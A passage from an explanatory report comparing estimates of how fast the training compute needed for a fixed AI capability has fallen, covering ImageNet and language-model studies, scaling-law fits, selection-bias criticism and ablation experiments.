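Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow.

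To include progress, they assume that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. If t is the number of years since a reference date, then

effective model size = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective data = D × e^(g_D × t)

where g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues use other symbols for them.) Putting these into the scaling law gives the equation to fit:

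L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

The researcher knows L, N, D and t for each model. A computer then searches for the values of the other quantities that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones.

The halving time follows from the growth rates. Suppose a developer wants the same loss t years later. The second term stays the same if N shrinks by a factor of e^(g_N × t), and the third stays the same if D shrinks by a factor of e^(g_D × t). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it falls by the product of the two factors, e^((g_N + g_D) × t). It has halved when this product equals 2:

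halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

If effective model size grew at a rate of 0.4 a year and effective data at 0.5, the halving time would be 0.693 / 0.9 = 0.77 years, or a little over nine months.

The fit needs many models with a published size, amount of data, release date and loss on the same text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models and could use 231 of them. The fit also relies on the strong assumptions that progress is steady, that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, and that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. Some let the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the version they chose, so the data cannot show whether better methods help equally at every scale. The fit also cannot separate better training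 text from better use of the same text, because both raise effective data.

The effects of time and scale are hard to separate because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. The fit separates them using models that are unusual for their year, such as a small recent model or a large early one. In the online discussion of their ImageNet study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu say that more such models would help substantially. Few exist, partly because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones in small runs, so researchers have little reason to publish small-scale comparisons.

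### The ImageNet estimate from a fitted law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues adapted their method from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which applied it to 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu took each network's accuracy from the paper that introduced it and estimated its training compute, usually from its design, the number of images and the number of epochs. They used at most three networks from any paper and left out later re-implementations. They also left out networks designed by automated architecture search, which excluded EfficientNet, the last record-holder in the retraining study.

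Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so they used a different formula from the one for loss:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In this formula C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

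The formula expresses compute and the number of images as multiples of AlexNet's. It multiplies σ(C) by σ(D), so a network short of either compute or data has low accuracy however much it has of the other. The constants α₁ and β₁ set the starting level in 2012. The year coefficients measure improvement in methods, and the remaining two coefficients measure the benefit of more compute and more images.

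The best fit has α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C, while a year of better methods adds 0.159. Better methods therefore match a doubling of compute in 0.107 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the average from bootstrapping, which repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the data. β_year was close to zero and not statistically significant, so they conclude that better methods mainly saved compute and did little to reduce the number of images needed.

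The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over the seven years of the retraining study, a halving time of 8.95 months would mean a 670-fold fall in training compute. The fall would be 13-million-fold at the short end of the interval and 10-fold at the long end. The fit shows that training compute at a fixed accuracy fell, but leaves the rate very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month figure and pools it with estimates for language models.

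### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from better methods and how much from more compute and data. The split depends on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose an old classifier has an accuracy of 60%. Better methods alone would raise it to 70%, more compute alone to 65%, and both together to 80%. If the methods change first, they contribute 10 points and compute contributes 10. If compute changes first, it contributes 5 points and the methods contribute 15.

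A factor's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its average contribution over all possible orders. In this example it is 12.5 points for methods and 7.5 for compute, or 62.5% and 37.5% of the gain. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average. The table gives some of the results. BiT-L and ViT-e are later and much larger networks trained on far more images.

| Improvement | Better methods | More compute | More data |
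|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (a variant of ResNet) to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of the improvement in image-classification accuracy to compute, 45% to better methods and 10% to data. Methods contributed most in the early years, and scale became more important later. These shares are calculated using the fitted equation's predictions for combinations nobody trained, such as ResNet-50's methods with AlexNet's compute, so they are only as reliable as the equation.

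### Why the fitted estimate is faster than the retraining result

The 16-month halving time from retraining lies within the fitted interval, so the two studies are consistent. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central estimate is shorter.

They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Early networks can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, whereas a hard one may be out of their reach at any price, so better methods seem to save more. Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculations show the effect:

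| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving time changes little for accuracy targets between 60% and 80%. At 88%, near the best accuracy of the time, it drops to about three weeks. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and the table gives a halving time of nearly eight months for a 60% target, half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. (The paper at one point gives AlexNet's accuracy as 36.7%, which is its error rate.) An easy target therefore does not explain the gap between 9 and 16 months. The choice of networks and how compute is estimated probably matter more.

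Their other reason is that old networks run faster with new software libraries, so retraining them today hides some of the progress. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs much the same operations in less time. The argument could explain part of the gap only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from training time, multiplying that time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed rate of use, often 30%.

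### Whitfill's criticism

The fitted law assumes that all developers have equally good methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can distort the estimate, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the largest runs also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the size of the runs. It then overstates the benefit of scale and attributes too little of the improvement over time to algorithmic progress.

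The fit can also overstate progress. A developer with better methods may need less compute to release a leading model and may use no more than that. Small runs then do surprisingly well, so the fit underestimates how much scale matters and attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms.

A hypothetical example with two laboratories shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model's score rises by one point each time its effective compute doubles, and methods double in efficiency every year, so the true halving time is 12 months. The large laboratory uses 16 units of compute in year 0 and 64 in year 2, while the small one uses 4 and then 16.

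| | Large lab, year 0 | Small lab, year 0 | Large lab, year 2 | Small lab, year 2 | Fitted halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good methods | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 months |
| Large lab's methods twice as good | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 36 months |
| Small lab's methods twice as good | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 months |

In the middle row, the large laboratory has four times as much compute as the small one in each year and scores 3 points more. Someone who assumes equal methods concludes that each doubling of compute is worth 1.5 points. Each laboratory doubles its compute twice in two years, which would account for 3 of the 4 points it gains and leave 1 point for better methods, or half a point a year. At the apparent 1.5 points per doubling, half a point is a third of a doubling, so the estimated halving time is three years. In the last row, the same reasoning gives three doublings a year. The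 equation fits all four scores exactly in every row, so a good fit does not rule out this error.

Whitfill ran a larger simulation using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' collection. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fit estimated 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed the methods vary.

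Some evidence suggests that, in practice, the error makes the estimated growth rate of effective data too high. Controlled experiments, in which the methods stay the same, put the exponent β for data at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes it about nine times lower. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their collection. The factor of nine is best taken as a sign of how large the error could be. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the researchers behind the fit calls the criticism potentially quite devastating.

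Mertens and colleagues found that methods differ a great deal between developers. They fitted benchmark scores for 809 language models, with a separate efficiency level for each major developer. The most efficient developer needed about 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Estimating efficiency by developer accounts for differences between companies that stay constant over time, but not for differences between one company's models, which were also large. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The bias therefore remains if a company spends more compute on the models for which it has its best methods.

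### Ablations and scaling experiments

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments, which let the researcher decide how much compute each method gets. In an ablation, the researcher replaces one part of a modern training recipe with its older equivalent and measures that part's compute multiplier at a fixed loss.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed several components of small language models one at a time, and then changed several at once. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Some improvements solve the same problem, so combining them helps less than their separate multipliers suggest. Multiplying the results of single ablations can therefore greatly overstate the total gain.

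An ablation at one size gives the multiplier only at that size. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method with C / f(C) operations does as well as the old method with C. To estimate it, a researcher trains both methods at a series of sizes, tunes each method fairly, fits a scaling law to each, and measures the distance between the two curves along the compute axis.

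The multiplier grows with scale if the new method's curve is steeper than the old one's. For example, the old method might follow the invented scaling law given at the start, in which the loss is 4 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.05), while the new method has the same loss at 10²⁰ operations but an exponent of −0.06.

| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Compute multiplier |
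|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1.6 |
| 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10 |

An experiment at 10²⁰ operations would show no benefit from this method. Scaling experiments can detect such a benefit only if they cover a wide enough range of compute, and they are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. Experiments also cover only the improvements that someone chose to test, and companies keep many of their improvements secret.

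### The choice of reference, benchmark and target

The same table shows why the reference method matters. Suppose developers adopt the new method in year 0, invent nothing further, and use ten times more compute each year. Their efficiency grows 1.6-fold every year relative to the old method but does not grow relative to the new one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that real estimates of progress can likewise look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

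The main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues has a related problem, because it depends on which family of models is used as a reference. They measured how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. The compute needed for a given capability fell about 4-fold a year with Meta's LLaMA 2 models as the reference family, and about 20-fold a year with LLaMA 3.1. Extra compute seems to help less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to methods. They do not know why the families differ.

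Measured progress also depends on the benchmark. Between the earliest and latest models in Mertens and colleagues' collection, the efficiency gain that all developers shared was 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems, possibly because some developers concentrated on mathematics. A benchmark that developers train for will show faster progress than one they ignore, though Ho, Denain and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between benchmarks that leading companies report and ones they do not.

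Benchmarks also wear out. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues use a formula that makes the problem easy to see:

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same function as before, and a is larger for benchmarks whose questions are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 4, models that are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units better score 88%, 98.2% and 99.8%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so starting from a score of 50%, the first year of progress adds 40 points and the third adds about 1. A few questions with wrong official answers are enough to hide a difference that small.

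After a benchmark saturates, anyone can still train a new network to a fixed accuracy, such as 79.1% on ImageNet, and count the operations. But a series based on published results ends, because developers stop reporting scores on a test that every new model passes. The replacement test usually can't extend the old series backwards, because older models score near zero on it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues built their capability scale to try to get around this. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with scores on at least four of them. Models that took both an easier and a harder benchmark link the two, so all the capabilities and difficulties can be estimated together. The scale covers a longer period than any single benchmark, but it reduces each model to one number, and models have different strengths. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better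 than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The scale is also least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where few models have yet scored well.

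## The view that language models have become cheaper to train at a fixed ability

One explanation of the contrast between image and language training is that only frontier models need more compute than before. On this view, the compute needed to train a language model to a given ability has fallen at least as fast as it did for image classifiers, so matching an older model such as GPT-3 would now take far less compute.

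### Machine translation from 2014 to 2017

Hernandez and Brown also made an early comparison of this kind for language in the paper that reported their ImageNet result. It covered three Google systems on a standard test of English-to-French translation. Seq2Seq (2014) and GNMT (2016) were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer (2017) relates all the words of a passage to one another in parallel, and became the basis of nearly all later language models.

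For each pair, Hernandez and Brown divided the compute of the older system by the compute the Transformer had used when it reached the same score. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller of two Transformer models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its whole run and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through:

compute multiplier = 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

GNMT took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and matched GNMT after about 68% of its run:

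compute multiplier = 1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

A 61-fold fall over three years gives a halving time of about six months. By comparison, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell only 4.3-fold in the first three years after it appeared. The 9-fold fall over one year gives a halving time of about four months, but the year is rounded up from the nine months between GNMT (September 2016) and the Transformer (June 2017). A 9-fold fall over nine months works out to about 20-fold a year, though a yearly rate means little over such a short period.

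This evidence is weaker than the image record. Each result compares only two systems, and the compute figures are estimates for the original runs, whereas for ImageNet the experimenters retrained most of the networks. Both comparisons also end with the Transformer, which was an unusually large advance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated its compute multiplier over other designs at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate they found, so progress will look fast over any short period that ends in 2017.

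### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covers a much longer period. Its 231 usable models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The researchers took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance by the loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. In the main analysis they used at most three models per paper, so that a paper with many similar models would not dominate.

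The time-dependent scaling law described in the previous section gives an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year. Pooling the ten versions of the equation that best predicted held-out results gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the main interval.

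Over the seven years of the ImageNet record, a halving time of 8.4 months would reduce the training compute needed by about 1,000-fold, compared with 44-fold for image classifiers. Even the slow end of the interval would give a 59-fold reduction. But much of this difference comes from the method. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a similar equation to image classifiers and got a halving time of 8.95 months, almost the same as for language models. This is good evidence that the two fields have progressed at similar rates, although both intervals are wide.

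Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They don't regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up, and the results show no sign that progress slowed after the Transformer appeared.

### The shares of better methods and added compute

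The same researchers found that added compute contributed more than better methods to the improvement of language models. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, the compute used in training grew about a million-fold, while better methods had the same effect as a further 22,000-fold increase. Together, these amount to a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, with added compute accounting for more than half of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

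The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation and is sensitive to the halving time. It uses the shorter halving time, estimated from the ten best equations. At 8.4 months per halving, nine years would give a gain of only about 7,400-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also say they have no compelling evidence that a developer could use every modern technique to match a very large model with an extremely small one.

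They used Shapley values to split the improvement from one particular model to another into shares, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for images. The table combines their figures for larger models and more data into one share for added compute. The LSTM is an improved kind of recurrent network.

| Improvement | Added compute | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
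| Recurrent network (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Better methods can account for a small share of progress even while the compute needed to reach a fixed performance falls rapidly, because developers were adding compute even faster than methods improved. Training compute doubled about every six months, or grew fourfold a year, while methods improved 2.7-fold a year.

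Mertens and colleagues found both trends in one set of models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, they compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% on MMLU-Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used roughly 5,000 times more compute. They estimated that the added compute could explain the whole improvement. For a low fixed score, they compared Google's Flan UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which did slightly better with a fiftieth of the compute. Progress shared across the field and advantages specific to the developer contributed about equally to that saving. The 50-fold figure probably overstates the saving, though, because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute count appears to cover only the retraining.

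### Estimates from models released since 2023

Newer studies measure ability with benchmarks instead of loss, and most find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scale described in the previous section and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b rises as methods improve. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models since 2023, leaving out those known to be distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

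e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

By this estimate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no added compute. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so methods contributed a little over half of the improvement. That is a much larger share than in the older study of loss, though the two studies cover different periods and measure ability differently.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which LLaMA generation supplies k, the 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried other approaches on the same collection of models:

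- When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the rate was 9 times a year.
- When they estimated k from all models at once, it was 2.7 times a year. They expect this to be too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so compute gets some of the credit for the methods.
- When they fitted the effects of compute and release date together, it was 20 times a year.
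- When they traced the models that used the least compute at each capability level, the median was 10 times a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated an even faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher studies what he calls catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. The ImageNet record measures the same quantity. Catch-up progress may be faster than improvement in methods at the frontier, because later developers know that the ability is achievable and can train smaller models on the first model's outputs.

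Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores, he tracked over time the least training compute any published model had used to reach that score, as described in the previous section. The median of the twelve slopes is a 16-fold fall in compute each year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

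The median is safer than the weighted average. The slopes range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the highest comes from six models released within seven months of 2025. Without that score level, the weighted average is about 25-fold instead of 57-fold, with the same weights.

A commenter on the forum version of Scher's post argued that the results depended on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Starting the series with a model that used unusually high compute makes the later fall look steep. When Scher removed both models, the weighted estimate fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the two models were not the main cause and that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up progress, but still thought Scher's figures were too high. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold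 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. They used the time horizon defined by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of a software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Their estimate comes from the formula

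growth from methods = (growth of time horizon / s) − growth of training compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic and s is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% increase in compute. They estimated s at about 0.45 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

To illustrate the formula with round numbers, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months. It then grows at a rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing this by 0.454 gives 2.62. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.39 of that, and the remaining 1.23 corresponds to a 3.4-fold improvement in methods each year. If compute grows fivefold instead, methods improve 2.7-fold a year, so moderate errors in the compute figures matter. With the actual data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 37.

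Their measure is closer to useful work than a loss or an exam score, and it includes some of the gains from post-training. But s comes from only two families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them.

### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

Anson Ho, first author of both studies by Ho and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models in Epoch AI's newsletter. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, its 2020 model. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

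GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b were trained with equal compute but differ in ability, so measuring progress at a fixed ability requires estimating how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models gives a rough estimate. It implies that the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, or between about 40-fold and 4,000-fold over a little more than five years.

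The estimated saving may be too small. OpenAI's later models had better methods as well as more compute, so the relationship probably overstates what compute alone would have done for GPT-3. The estimate may instead be too large, because gpt-oss-20b, unlike GPT-3, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The developers of gpt-oss-20b may also have used outputs from larger models, whose compute is not counted.

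### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models are an example of a large gain from one change in training. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train it to write out long chains of reasoning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute multiplier in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. They then divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, assuming that o1 was trained from it.

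The multiplier was about 9 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the order of 10 across that test and two mathematics tests. Yet Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. Their central estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similar, with individual results between 1 and 100.

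Part of this gain comes from using more compute after training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of better training from that of longer reasoning. They found that the two contributed about equally, so a total multiplier of 10 would be a factor of about 3 from each. Extended reasoning made the answers 10 to 20 times longer. A developer can therefore reach the same mathematics score with much less training compute, but each answer takes more compute to produce.

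The gain also depends on the task, so the tenfold saving for mathematics does not hold for language models in general. Scores barely improved on a creative-writing benchmark or on one for identifying where a photograph was taken, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

### The estimates in the same units

The table converts the main estimates to a yearly factor and a halving time. The ranges are 95% intervals unless the table says otherwise.

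| Estimate | Models from | Times per year | Range | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, retrained networks (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.68 | not given | 16 |
| Images, fitted equation (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–10 | 9.0 |
| Translation, Seq2Seq to Transformer (Hernandez and Brown) | 2014–2017 | 3.9 | not given | 6.1 |
| Translation, GNMT to Transformer (Hernandez and Brown) | 2016–2017 | 9 | not given | 3.8 |
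| Loss on standard texts (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 8.4 |
| Combined benchmarks, main approach (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50, across model families | 4.6 |
| Benchmark index, median (Scher) | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000, across score levels | 3.0 |
| Benchmark index, weighted average (Scher) | 2023–2025 | 57 | as above | 2.1 |
| Time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 | 6.6 |
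| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 (Epoch AI) | 2020–2025 | 2–5 | not given | 5.2–12 |

Every central estimate of the yearly fall in training compute for language models is above the 1.68-fold fall for retrained image networks. Estimates based on recent benchmarks are generally higher than the one based on loss, partly because benchmark scores also reflect post-training.

Papers from the second half of 2026 still draw on these studies. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the published range as 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses the 8.4-month halving time. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate is close to several in the table, but it is based on what users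 pay to run models, so it is not a separate measurement of training compute.

### Objections to the estimates

Anson Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", although he thinks the overall claim is right. With their error bars, the estimates he collected imply that the compute requirement falls by a factor of between about 1.1 and 300 each year. It would take more than seven years to halve at the low end and about six weeks at the high end. The range is this wide mainly because data are lacking, especially on training compute.

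The 8.4-month estimate also depends on statistical assumptions. If Whitfill's argument about selection bias, described in the previous section, is right, the growth rate behind the estimate could be as much as nine times lower. At that extreme, the yearly factor would be about 1.1 instead of 2.7, well below the rate for images. The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 is evidence against so low a figure, because it suggests a gain of at least 40-fold over five years, while a factor of 1.1 a year would give less than a doubling.

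Few companies disclose how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody can reliably calculate how fast the compute needed for the same gains from it is falling. A study of loss after pre-training can underestimate efficiency gains because it misses the improvement from reasoning training. A study of benchmark scores includes that improvement, but it can overestimate efficiency gains if it leaves out some of the compute used for post-training. Ho lists only one estimate for post-training alone, an informal figure of 3 times a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

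Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a small difference, 0.12 capability units, between benchmarks that leading companies report and ones they do not. At their average value of k, this corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. An error of that size would matter over a few months but could not explain a sixfold fall repeated every year. Their test would not detect tuning that raised scores on both groups, but Ho thinks the problem should make people only slightly more doubtful about fast progress.

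In reply to the objections, Ho argues that different methods still agree on a rate of "several times per year". He doubts that this is a coincidence and adds that the rate fits the gpt-oss-20b comparison and the views of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

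The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because the three newer studies all use Epoch AI's compute estimates and two of them depend on how the same Llama 3.1 models improve with size. But the study of loss and the translation comparisons use largely separate data, and they also give rates above 1.68. The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed ability has therefore probably fallen at least as fast as it did for image classifiers, though a claim of 10-fold or 60-fold a year needs much better evidence. The ImageNet result is firmer than these language estimates because it comes from retraining old and new models under the same conditions, and none of them does.

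## The view that efficiency gains depend on large-scale training

Another explanation of the contrast between images and language is that the main advances in language modeling save a small proportion of compute in small runs and a much larger proportion in large ones. Most of the estimates in the previous section assume instead that a better method saves the same proportion in every run. If this explanation is right, the advances benefit developers who already have large infrastructure and do not remove the need for it. A compute multiplier that grows with training compute is called a scale-dependent gain.

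Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain to advances that do little in small models, and argues that developers needed a lot of compute to find and test them. These are separate claims, because a method that helps only in large runs might still take little compute to discover.

### How the saving can grow with compute

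The reducible loss is the part of a model's loss that more training can remove. Suppose that for each method it follows a power law:

reducible loss = k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, k sets the overall level of the loss, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Give the old method the constants k₁ and α₁ and the new one k₂ and α₂. The two reach the same loss when

k₁ × C_old^(−α₁) = k₂ × C_new^(−α₂)

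Solving for C_old and dividing by C_new gives the compute multiplier:

C_old / C_new = (k₁ / k₂)^(1/α₁) × C_new^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows as a power of compute.

The constants that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small language models provide a worked example. In the November 2026 version of their paper, k is 39.7 and α is 0.067 for an LSTM, the main kind of language model before 2017. For an early-style Transformer, k is 74.9 and α is 0.089. With 10²⁰ operations, the Transformer's reducible loss is 74.9 × (10²⁰)^(−0.089), or 1.243. The LSTM reaches that loss at

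(39.7 / 1.243)^(1/0.067) ≈ 2.8 × 10²² operations

so the multiplier is about 280. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Compute of the Transformer | Compute the LSTM needs for the same loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the multiplier. Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments, and the others depend on both power laws continuing to hold in much larger runs.

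### The small savings from most changes

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, retuning the learning rate for each version and measuring the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions could reach.

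| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for choosing each training step | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

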